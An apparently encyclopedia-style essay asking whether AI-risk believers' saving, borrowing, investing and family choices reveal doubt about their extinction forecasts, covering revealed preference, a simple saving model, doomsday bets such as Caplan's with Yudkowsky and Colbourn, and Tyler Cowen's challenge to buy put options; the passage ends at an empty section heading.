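# Do AI-risk believers' savings and life choices show they doubt their own forecasts?

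## What the charge is, and what a forecast of catastrophe implies for conduct

AI-risk believers, whom critics often call "doomers", are people who publicly give a substantial probability to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both camps use "p(doom)" for the probability a person states, and "timeline" for a forecast of when AI with a given ability will arrive. Most of the argument about these forecasts is over how fast AI is improving and whether anyone can control it. A smaller argument, mostly between economists and the people they criticise, is over how the forecasters live.

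Critics argue that a person who expected catastrophe within a decade or two would save little, borrow freely, bet against the stock market and hesitate to have children. They say believers mostly don't behave this way, so either believers don't hold the view they profess or the view deserves little weight. Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, press this argument hardest. Caplan has a public bet that the world will not end, and Cowen keeps asking believers why they hold no short positions, which are investments that gain when a price falls. A related argument is based on interest rates rather than individual behavior. Rates should be high if savers in general expected either catastrophe or great wealth.

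Cowen has been asking this question for some time. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on the blog he co-writes, describes an informal debate at a Berkeley conference where many believers insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise. By August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he was telling believers that short positions "reveal your true soul".

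### What an act reveals

The remark about the soul is a loose version of a standard method in economics called revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose rather than from what they say. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 with shoppers in mind. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another presumably likes the first at least as well. The method is appealing because a purchase costs the buyer money, while a statement usually doesn't. Critics of the believers stretch the method by using it to infer what people believe.

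Inferring what people believe from what they do is harder than it looks. In the textbook account of choice under risk, a person weighs each outcome by multiplying its probability by how much they care about it. An observer sees only the choice, and many combinations of probability and concern would produce the same one. A man who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, but he may also not mind getting wet, own no umbrella, or plan to take a taxi. To infer his forecast, an observer has to know his aims, his options and his other beliefs about the day.

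Extinction makes the problem worse, because nobody would be left to spend the money. Someone offered a ticket that pays $1,000 the day after everybody dies would pay nothing for it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%, so we can't infer their p(doom) from the price.

A person's other beliefs matter as much as their aims. The August post quotes Tom Chivers, a science writer whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, though he sees a smaller chance that it will kill everyone. If Chivers bet against the market, he would probably lose money, and he could not spend his winnings if AI killed everyone. Cowen replies that put options, contracts that pay if a price falls below a set level, cost little, and that most bad futures would give investors some warning. This is a serious reply, but it concerns which trades suit Chivers's views, and that question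 has to be settled before his lack of a short position counts as evidence of anything.

### Insincere, inconsistent or wrong

If the observer does know all this and the conduct still does not fit the forecast, the critic might draw any of three conclusions. The believer might be insincere, stating a probability he does not believe because it brings him attention, funding or friends. He might be inconsistent, believing the probability but never taking it into account when he plans his pension, much as plenty of people who accept that they will die have not made a will. Or the forecast might be wrong, and the probability of an AI catastrophe much lower than he states.

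These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse. The August post ends by suggesting that perhaps believers' "own intuitions realize" that AI "really won't be that bad after all". People can only realize what is true, so using "realize" turns a guess about what believers privately think into a statement about AI.

People's conduct is not enough to show whether their forecasts are true. A doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite, but tobacco still causes cancer. Someone can also act sincerely and consistently on a false forecast, like a man who empties his pension because a preacher has named the date the world will end, and is left short of money when it doesn't.

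Conduct matters somewhat to people who cannot judge the technical case and must rely on those who can. If they learn that a forecaster does not believe his own number, they should disregard it and return to what they believed before he spoke, but they have no reason to believe the opposite. Only his testimony loses weight, since a reader can check any measurements or arguments he offers without asking about his savings. The exception is a forecaster who may have private knowledge. An executive who praises his company while selling its shares gives outsiders some reason to think it is in trouble. By the same logic, an AI researcher who warns of extinction while planning a forty-year retirement might know something reassuring. The plan would be weak evidence about AI, and only if it really conflicts with the warning.

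### How far believers differ

Whether a plan is at odds with a forecast depends on the forecast, and believers' forecasts vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the risk at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, 10% to 20%. AI researchers at large give lower estimates, which also vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers who were asked the same question in a 2023 survey. The researchers' median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

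The dates vary just as widely. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

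Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an open letter to his family on 26 November 2026. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports the letter's main claim that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity before the end of 2030 is close to a coin toss.

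Two weeks earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had brought its timelines forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, again barring a slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task arrives before 2028. Less than three months before, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that the automated researcher would arrive before 2029. A timeline is not a p(doom), so a household that accepted the whole update would learn that something very large may happen soon, but not what it would be. The forecast also moved a long way between August and November, which is a reason for caution before rearranging a thirty-year mortgage around it.

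Some forecasters still give longer timelines. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) list published arrival dates from 2027 to 2047 for transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. (Their own definition is stricter and requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than people.) All of those dates fall before a thirty-year-old would retire, though most fall after a sixty-year-old would.

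People use "doom" to mean different things. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The difference matters for retirement saving, because a person who has lost all say over the future may still need money to live in it. Several of those who state a p(doom) do not treat it as a measurement. Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess, and in *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making one up. A critic may conclude that people who give such numbers have no real belief in them, but it seems at least as natural to conclude that nobody should expect finely tuned finances from a person whose number is a gut feeling.

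### Three futures and what they call for

Growiec and Prettner sort predictions about advanced AI into three groups: extinction or permanent disempowerment; explosive growth, which they call "cornucopia"; and a middle ground, popular among economists, in which both the fears and the hopes are hugely exaggerated. A believer usually gives some probability to each. The table shows how it would make sense for a person to act if they were sure of each future.

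| Future | Saving | Borrowing | Shares | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before old age | Less | More, to spend: nobody collects | Sell and spend, or buy protection if a market fall will come first | Depends on the value of a short life; perhaps sooner |
| Boom | Less if one's own income will rise, more if only owners of capital gain | More, to invest, if returns beat the cost of the loan | Buy, AI companies above all | Easier to afford; a college fund matters less |
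| Little change | As financial advisers recommend | An ordinary mortgage | A diversified fund | No new reason either way |

A believer's shareholdings are hard to interpret. Someone certain of extinction would have reason to sell shares and someone certain of a boom would have reason to buy them, but many believers think a boom is the likelier outcome, or expect one first. The newsletter Slow Boring, answering Cowen, reports that the investment advice its author has had from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They suggest buying shares in Nvidia, the chip maker, or options that pay off if the whole market rises steeply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and of a boom at 60% may well own a great many shares, and that portfolio would look just like the portfolio of an enthusiast who has never worried about AI.

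The right amount to save also depends on which outcome someone expects. Expecting extinction is a reason to spend now, but expecting an economic boom from AI can be a reason to invest. On Growiec and Prettner's account, people keep their jobs after transformative AI only as long as they cost less than machines, while output could come to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. People without capital would then do badly unless others shared the proceeds with them, so the time to acquire it would be during the last years of good wages.

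Borrowing is the only choice considered here that makes sense under both catastrophe and an AI-driven boom. Someone expecting catastrophe might borrow for a holiday, while someone expecting a boom might borrow to buy shares. The probability of catastrophe can't by itself settle whether to have children. A couple who think ten good years are worth having might have a child despite a forecast that would deter a couple who think parents owe a child a full life.

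### How much a forecast should change saving

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks in the rest of its headline whether people should still invest in a pension. A toy model gives a fairly clear answer.

A person has wealth W to divide between now and old age, and reaches old age with probability q. She has no other income. Her utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, whether she starts poor or rich. She does not discount the future merely for being in the future. If she saves a share s of her wealth, she wants to maximise

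log((1 − s)W) + q · log(sW).

The best s is the one at which moving a little more money into old age no longer helps, so that 1/(1 − s) = q/s. Solving for s gives

s = q/(1 + q).

Investment returns do not affect the answer. A higher return multiplies whatever she spends in old age by a fixed factor, and with logarithmic utility this adds the same amount to her utility whatever she chooses.

If she is certain to reach old age, she saves 50% of what she has. She saves 47% at q = 0.9, 33% at q = 0.5, and 9% at q = 0.1. A 10% p(doom) therefore changes her saving too little to detect from her bank statements. Even odds of catastrophe cut her saving by a third, which is a real change, but she still saves 33%. Her saving approaches zero only when catastrophe is nearly certain. "He still has a pension" is thus a poor argument against someone with a p(doom) like Hinton's. It would be a good argument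 against someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe before retirement, since the formula implies that person would save only 0.01%.

A catastrophe lowers q only if it arrives before she is old and leaves her dead or with no use for money, so q is not simply one minus p(doom). Ordinary mortality also keeps q below 1, even with no risk of catastrophe. If that alone puts q at 0.85, she saves 46%, and adding a 10% p(doom) lowers this to 43%.

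By similar reasoning, a person whose spending would otherwise stay level gains by borrowing to spend only if the yearly chance of not being there to repay exceeds, roughly, the loan's real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation). A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, and few loans have a real rate that low. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 is about 16% a year, which would make an ordinary personal loan look cheap to someone who expects no slowdown and assumes that disempowerment would cancel the debt.

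Some of what the model leaves out matters more than a modest p(doom), and the largest omission is probably future income. Suppose the saver is certain to reach old age and expects a boom to give her income then worth half her present wealth. Her best saving rate falls from 50% to 25%, a drop ten times as large as a 10% chance of extinction would cause. An observer who saw her cut her saving might conclude that she has a high p(doom) when she is actually an optimist.

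Bad but survivable futures are a reason to save more. If AI takes a believer's job but leaves her alive, or causes a disaster short of extinction, she will want savings more than she would have in a normal world, and people who fear extinction tend to fear these outcomes too. Many American employers also match part of what a worker pays into a retirement account, though early withdrawal usually costs income tax plus a 10% penalty. If the match is generous, a worker who can withdraw the money after changing jobs may end up with more by contributing, even if she plans to spend it all within five years.

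## Bets on the end of the world and the challenge to short the market

Nobody can collect on a bet that pays after extinction, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays at once, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on a set date. A pessimist who turns out to be right has had the optimist's money to spend before the end.

Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control.

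### What accepting the money reveals

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and owes 2X in T years if the world survives. Let p be his probability that it doesn't. If money earned no return in the meantime, he would gain X for certain and lose 2X with probability 1 − p, so he should accept only if p is above 50%.

Money does earn something, though, and 13 years is a long time. At a real return of r a year, a debt of 2X due in T years costs the equivalent of 2X/(1 + r)^T today, so he should accept if

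p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

At a 5% real return, $100 grows to about $189 over 13 years and the threshold falls to about 6%. At 2%, the threshold is about 35%. At 5.5% it disappears, because $100 would double by 2030. Caplan describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below that level. So someone could have reason to bet on the end of the world while thinking it very unlikely.

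Yudkowsky wrote in a comment under the announcement that his bet with Caplan "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit both streaks by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He acknowledged that people might read something into his choice of date, since survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for.

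Caplan took nine years to find another taker. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world still exists on the same day in 2030. Because the money has less than four years to grow this time, the threshold is about 40% at a 5% real return. If the world survives, Colbourn will have paid roughly 20% annual interest above inflation. Caplan notes that these terms are much better for him than the old ones, and says believers ought to think the opposite because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

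Colbourn already had a larger bet running with Vasco Grilo. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo, who had come to prefer giving to animal welfare over AI safety, sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he names, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024.

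Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at everything, was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom once it arrived. Grilo expected his money to grow by 20% otherwise, so he needed only a 60% chance of full repayment for the bet to be worthwhile. By the same calculation, Colbourn needed a 40% chance that doom would prevent repayment. In the comments on the post, he put that chance at about 50%, so the bet fitted his forecast, though he said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year term.

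### A loan with unusual terms

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked under Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either. A believer who borrowed $100 in 2017 at a real rate of 5% would owe $189 in 2030, while Caplan wanted $200. Extinction would cancel both debts, so the bank loan is the better deal whatever the believer's p(doom), and refusing Caplan's bet is evidence only that he can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere. His total borrowing might be better evidence of what he believes, and Caplan does also complain that no believer he has met is borrowing heavily.

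Colbourn could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though that rate was not guaranteed to last. At that rate, a €10,000 loan would have grown to about €14,200 by January 2028, less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he promised Grilo. Critics in the thread told him the bet was a bad one even given his own beliefs. He replied that he wanted to show he was serious, and that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. These are sensible reasons, but they make it harder to infer his forecast from the bet, because a campaigner who values the publicity will accept terms that his probability alone would not justify.

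The optimist also may not get paid. He is lending to someone who expects not to be around when the debt falls due, and who might reasonably spend everything before then. One commenter on Grilo's bet argued that a person nearly certain of doom should put all his money into preventing it and worry about his reputation only if everyone survived. Colbourn replied that burning the commons for short-term gain was what had got the world into this mess. Grilo trusted Colbourn and expected the bet to deliver 90% of its possible benefit.

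A less trusting optimist would ask for security, which removes most of the pessimist's reason to bet. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to put aside about $106 in 2017 at a 5% return. Caplan gave him only $100, so he would have had $6 less to spend before 2030 than if he had not bet. The problem is smaller for a believer who already keeps savings in case the world survives, as Colbourn said he did, because he can pledge money he was not going to spend. It is worst for the person whose belief the bet was supposed to demonstrate, someone who is sure of doom and has arranged his finances accordingly.

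### When an offer of money does reveal belief

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, told his followers that the world would end on 21 May 2011. Before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered members of the group prizes of varying amounts, payable before or after it (*The economics of faith*, 2016). Followers who only half believed should have been willing to wait for a large enough later prize, but varying the prizes did not change the group's choices. The researchers concluded that the beliefs were extreme and sincere. Cowen agreed in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), writing that millenarian cults "really mean it", at least in the experimental context.

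The design worked because Camping had named a day close enough that interest hardly mattered, and because the experimenters made all the payments, so nobody had to trust a follower to settle a debt. AI forecasts mostly lack these features. If a follower who trusts the experimenters and cares only about the money takes $5 now over $50 shortly after the date, she must think the chance of doomsday is above 90%, because at 90% the later prize would be worth exactly $5 to her on average.

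Given the same offer, someone who sees a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years should want about $5.56 in a decade in place of $5 now. That is an extra return of about 1% a year, which no experimenter could distinguish from ordinary impatience. The method can detect near-certainty about catastrophe next month, but it reveals little about belief in a modest probability spread over years.

Researchers who pay people for accurate forecasts face a similar problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee whose manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay her afterwards for accuracy. She will be paid only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero, whatever she believes. Experts paid to forecast global catastrophes have the same incentive to understate the risk.

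One way around this is to reward forecasters for matching each other's answers rather than for predicting the event correctly. In reciprocal scoring, each group of forecasters earns more the closer its median is to another group's median. In a trial with 1,284 participants, a version of this scheme produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking people. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and judged the evidence still too limited to recommend using them.

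### Bets that both sides can live to settle

Believers and sceptics can avoid much of this trouble by betting on something that leaves people around to pay. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll made such a bet on X, and several others joined in. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak and that peak is at least a year old. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound after a recession does not count. AI systems do not count as people, even if official statistics one day include them.

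MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these 4 to 1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. No money changed hands at the start, so interest distorts the odds much less than in a prepaid bet. The parties put nothing in escrow and rely on each other's reputations.

Some distortion remains. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that payment schemes that otherwise reward honesty stop doing so when forecasters discount the future and are paid only once the event occurs. Here MacAskill's side would collect as soon as the figures showed a boom, perhaps in 2030, but would not pay until early 2034 if no boom came. For someone who discounts at 5% a year, this difference in timing lowers the break-even chance from 20% to about 17%. But if MacAskill's side won, it would collect in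 a much richer country, where an extra $40,000 might matter less.

The bet is also almost no evidence of anyone's p(doom). If AI killed everyone in 2031 without a boom first, neither side would pay. The people who took the fast-growth side bet on a forecast about the economy, and an AI enthusiast with no fear of the technology could have made the same bet.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to cover bad outcomes too in his bet with Caplan. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either outcome is about 17%. He does not have to predict whether the change will be good or bad, and if output fell by half, there would still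 be someone to pay him. Caplan is the judge, which suggests that the two men trust each other.

### Cowen's case for buying puts

Cowen wants believers to trade in a market that already exists, rather than find someone like Caplan to bet with. In the best version of his argument, there will probably be warning before a catastrophe, share prices will fall when the warning comes, and a believer can profit from the fall in time to use the money before extinction.

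In *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, an October 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen lists ten replies he has heard from effective altruists to the challenge to short the market. Effective altruists try to do good by evidence and calculation, and many of them worry about AI. Their replies include that they don't want to gamble, that they don't know when disaster will come, and that they have made money on Nvidia. Cowen thinks all ten are mistakes. He answers the gambling objection by saying that a person with their views would be hedging, which means holding something that pays when the rest of life goes badly. In an addendum, he suggests repeatedly spending a small percentage of one's wealth on put options, without borrowing. He says this doesn't require a strong belief in efficient markets, only that prices should fall at some point once people see doom coming.

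By August 2026 Cowen was suggesting on Marginal Revolution that believers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts, which pay only after a very large fall, and keep the rest of their portfolio in shares. Those who turn out to be wrong can think of the cost as insurance they didn't need. Some believers object that markets are bad at pricing rare long-term risks. Cowen replies that if so, the puts are probably cheap, which is an even better reason to buy them. He gives believers no credit for owning AI shares, because those earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about everything.

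This is a much better challenge than "bet on extinction" because it is affordable, limits the loss, and is compatible with expecting a boom.

### Why a believer might still decline

Chivers replies that he expects a boom and fears a small chance of sudden extinction. That is a good reason not to short the whole market, but a weaker reason not to buy a cheap put while holding shares. To justify going without the put, a believer has to argue that the end may come before prices fall, or that the protection costs too much.

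Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, gives some support to the idea that stock prices may keep rising. He notes that for an investor, the important part of the safety view is that AI will be transformative, so the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. If AI companies grow more profitable right up until people lose control of their systems, an investor who bought puts every year will have lost the money spent on them.

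*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost from the newsletter Model Thinking, presents a formal version of the case for holding shares. In its model, an investor divides her money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom makes her value the future less, so she may spend more now, but it doesn't change how she divides the rest, because extinction would wipe out her bonds as well as her shares. However, the model assumes that each asset's average return and risk stay constant, which leaves out a crash on the way to doom. It refutes the crude argument that a high p(doom) means selling shares, but it doesn't address Cowen's argument.

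Cowen also argues against expecting a sudden end. In his other Marginal Revolution post of October 2024, he says that believers who don't expect prices to fall early are predicting that nothing in the coming years will persuade even the marginal investor, whose trades move the price. He asks why believers are convinced now if twenty more years of evidence will convince nobody.

He has a point, because people who think the evidence favours their view should expect others, on average, to come round to it. But if investors gradually raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 10% over ten years, profits due after the date of the feared catastrophe would lose only about 9% of their value. That is less than 1% a year, which ordinary gains could easily hide, and a far out-of-the-money put would pay nothing. Evidence that AI is dangerous may also be evidence that it is powerful,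 and so raise the profits investors expect. A believer can therefore hope to persuade investors without expecting a crash. The puts would help if investors were persuaded suddenly, for example after an AI disaster.

Most listed options expire within two or three years, so someone worried about a crash in the next ten or twenty has to keep buying new ones. At $10,000 a year, that costs $100,000 over a decade if the crash never comes.

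### What the puts would have to pay

Whether it makes sense to bet on a crash depends heavily on the forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose a one-year put pays 20 times its price if the market crashes and nothing otherwise, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of a crash is 5%. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year of a crash unrelated to an AI catastrophe, and that half of all AI catastrophes follow a crash that comes early enough for the holder to collect.

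A believer who gives catastrophe a 10% chance over ten years puts the yearly chance at about 1%. Adding half of that to the ordinary 2% gives a crash risk of about 2.5%, well short of the 5% needed to break even. At 50% over ten years, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 6.7% and the crash risk is 5.3%, just above break-even. The table varies the share of catastrophes that give warning and adds a believer who expects a 50% chance of catastrophe within four years.

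| Chance of AI catastrophe | Yearly crash risk if 10% give warning | If 50% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% over ten years | 2.7% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 50% over four years | 3.6% | 10% | 16% |

On these numbers, a believer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would lose money on puts, on average, even if there were warning before every catastrophe. If there is warning half the time, he expects to get back about 50 cents for each dollar he spends on them, while an investor with no fear of AI expects 40 cents. Most investors don't buy such puts, so the believer's failure to buy them is weak evidence that he doubts his forecast.

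For the believer who sees a 50% chance of the world ending within ten years, the decision whether to buy puts depends on how likely the end is to come with warning. Cowen and the people he met in Berkeley disagree about this. Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for someone who expects even odds within four years, which is roughly the forecast in Jurkovic's letter to his family if there is no slowdown. That person should want the puts unless he thinks warning is unlikely.

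A bet can be worth making even if it loses money on average. People insure their houses knowing that the insurer makes a profit, because money is worth more to them after a fire. If an AI crisis dragged on for years and cost a believer his job, a payout would be worth a great deal to him, so he might sensibly buy the puts even if he expected to lose money on them. The payout would be worth much less if the crisis lasted three weeks and ended in extinction, unless he could spend it on preventing the worst or, as Cowen suggests, on relieving suffering in Somalia. He would also need his broker to still be in business and paying out.

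## What believers do about saving, AI shares and children

Nearly everybody has to decide how much to save, and many have to decide whether to have children, while most people never buy a put option. Some believers have described these choices in public, and a few have changed their lives a good deal.

### Saving for old age

Nate Soares, who thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he does not save for retirement. That statement is stronger evidence than the detail that made the headline, his decade without payments into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. According to Gioino, he opened the account as an engineer at Google, which he left in 2014, and workers generally can't pay into a former employer's plan.

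With logarithmic utility, someone with a 50% chance of reaching old age would save only a third less than someone certain to reach it, so a person would need a bleaker forecast to stop saving altogether. Soares seems to have one. He is as sure of a bad outcome if somebody builds superintelligent AI as he would be of losing a chess game to Magnus Carlsen, although he thinks governments can still prevent anyone from building it. He also works full time on preventing it, so he may have better uses for his money than a pension.

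Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), recalls an earlier case in which staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. If the story is accurate, they were well informed and sincerely believed their forecast, but acting on it left them short of money in old age.

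Economists have looked for the same effect in whole populations. In a 1990 paper, Joel Slemrod compared industrial countries and found that private saving was lower where more people thought a world war likely. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that fear was the cause. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle later surveyed individual Americans and found that young adults overestimate their chance of dying soon. In their model of lifetime saving, young people with these beliefs save less than they would with accurate ones. Both results suggest that people who expect to die early still save, but somewhat less.

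At least one believer has described an adjustment of about that size. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one respondent said their timeline had shortened by about twenty years within a few months. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis, sought counselling, took antidepressants and moved into AI as a career. All their donations were going to reducing extinction risk, and they were spending more freely and giving more parties. But they were still saving for retirement, so a critic who looked only at their pension contributions would have missed these changes.

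### The case for saving anyway

In November 2026, after several forecasters had shortened their timelines, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on the forum LessWrong. The first two people to reply both argued against stopping. One thought that people who fear a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it, which gives them little reason to save less. The other was being more careful with money than before, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

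That second argument, that one might survive, is a sound reason to save something, but it doesn't justify saving as much as before. The right amount depends on the odds. In the logarithmic example, someone with a 20% chance of reaching old age should save 17% of her wealth, compared with 50% if she were sure of getting there.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gives advice closer to this. In 2023 he thought AI as capable as people would very likely destroy everything of value if it came reasonably soon, but he was unsure when it would come and thought it might not be in his readers' lifetimes. He told them to save most of what they would otherwise have saved. Some of his reasons are psychological. He argues that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but that even on these forecasts people have years left, and those who haven't prepared for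 a normal future will worry about that too. He also thinks money could be very useful in an emergency, including to influence the outcome.

He adds that Americans can withdraw from a retirement account early if they must, and that within a fairly small number of years the tax advantages outweigh the 10% penalty. The number of years depends on how her money would be taxed outside the account. Suppose a worker pays 24% tax on her wages and on each year's investment returns, and her investments return 7% a year. If she puts untaxed wages into a retirement account and empties it early, she keeps 66% of the balance after tax and the penalty. Outside the account, she starts with 76% as much, and it grows at about 5.3% a year after tax. The retirement account is worth more after about nine years. If she would otherwise hold shares and pay 15% tax on the gain only when she sells, it takes about 31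 years.

A believer who expects to need her money within five years, and whose employer contributes nothing, has a good reason to avoid a 401(k) even if she saves as much as ever. Someone else may run down his savings because he is optimistic about AI, not because he expects extinction. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post, gives reasons of this kind to spend more now. If AI makes goods abundant, people may eventually need less money to satisfy their wants, and governments may change the rules so that capital is less useful.

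### Borrowing as if nobody will collect

Caplan would look at believers' debts rather than their savings. He thinks people who took such a pessimistic view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but no believer he has met has claimed to do so.

Mowshowitz responds by asking what the borrower plans to do if the world still exists in 2033. If he means to repay the loan, he has to set money aside, so he can't spend much more than before. If he doesn't, he faces ruin if he is wrong about the date. Mowshowitz mentions the writer Cate Hall, who acted on an earlier belief of this kind and has since said she was very wrong, and he passes on a report of dozens of similar cases.

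Even someone with a very high p(doom) can easily be wrong about the date. Mowshowitz describes Yudkowsky's view in 2023 as roughly that human-level AI seemed inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapsed, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose a person was certain of extinction between 2023 and 2050 and thought every year equally likely. They would still have about an 81% chance, by their own forecast, of being alive to repay a five-year loan taken out at the start. The yearly risk of extinction over those five years is about 4%, less than the interest on most personal loans.

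Believers on ordinary salaries also can't borrow without limit, because banks lend against income or property. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which let people borrow a great deal for a long time at a fixed rate. But many people with no opinion about AI have mortgages, so having one doesn't distinguish a believer who follows his advice from them.

These replies work well for a forecast spread over decades, but less well for someone who expects even odds of catastrophe by the end of 2030, since at those odds an ordinary loan looks cheap. Such a person could still decline the loan because the half of futures in which he survives would be miserable, but he ought at least to be tempted. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outgrows human control within a few years, made the same point by offering to bet up to $10,000 against short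 timelines. He advised takers to use up any bank loans with better terms first and then take his bet as well.

Caplan's observation is also weaker than it looks because he relies on what believers tell him. Borrowing with no intention of repaying can be fraud, so anyone doing it on a large scale would have reason not to tell an economist who might write about it on his blog.

### AI shares, held in hope or in fear

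Many believers who keep saving invest in the AI companies they are afraid of. Yglesias argued in his reply to Cowen that the risk of extinction drives believers' policy proposals, but that an investor cares mostly about how powerful AI will become. People in AI safety had also advised him to take a job at Anthropic for the shares. He didn't, and says it would have paid off well.

Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the safety view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. Cowen's objection that shares are an easy bet relies on the same difficulty. Cowen is right about ordinary diversified portfolios, because believers who hold an index fund have taken no risk for their beliefs and can't cite their gains as proof that they meant what they said.

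Some believers object to AI shares on moral grounds. Mowshowitz advised against buying shares in any AI company that might be short of funds, because the money would help it build dangerous systems faster. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected what they could spend. A believer who owns no AI shares might therefore expect a bubble, or might expect AI to be so powerful that he doesn't want to help fund it.

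Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the company sold shares to the public. According to Gioino, he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Employees who resign usually give up any shares they have not yet earned, so acting on his views probably cost him money. If he described his colleagues correctly, though, those who stayed have the same fear and kept their shares.

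### Situational Awareness

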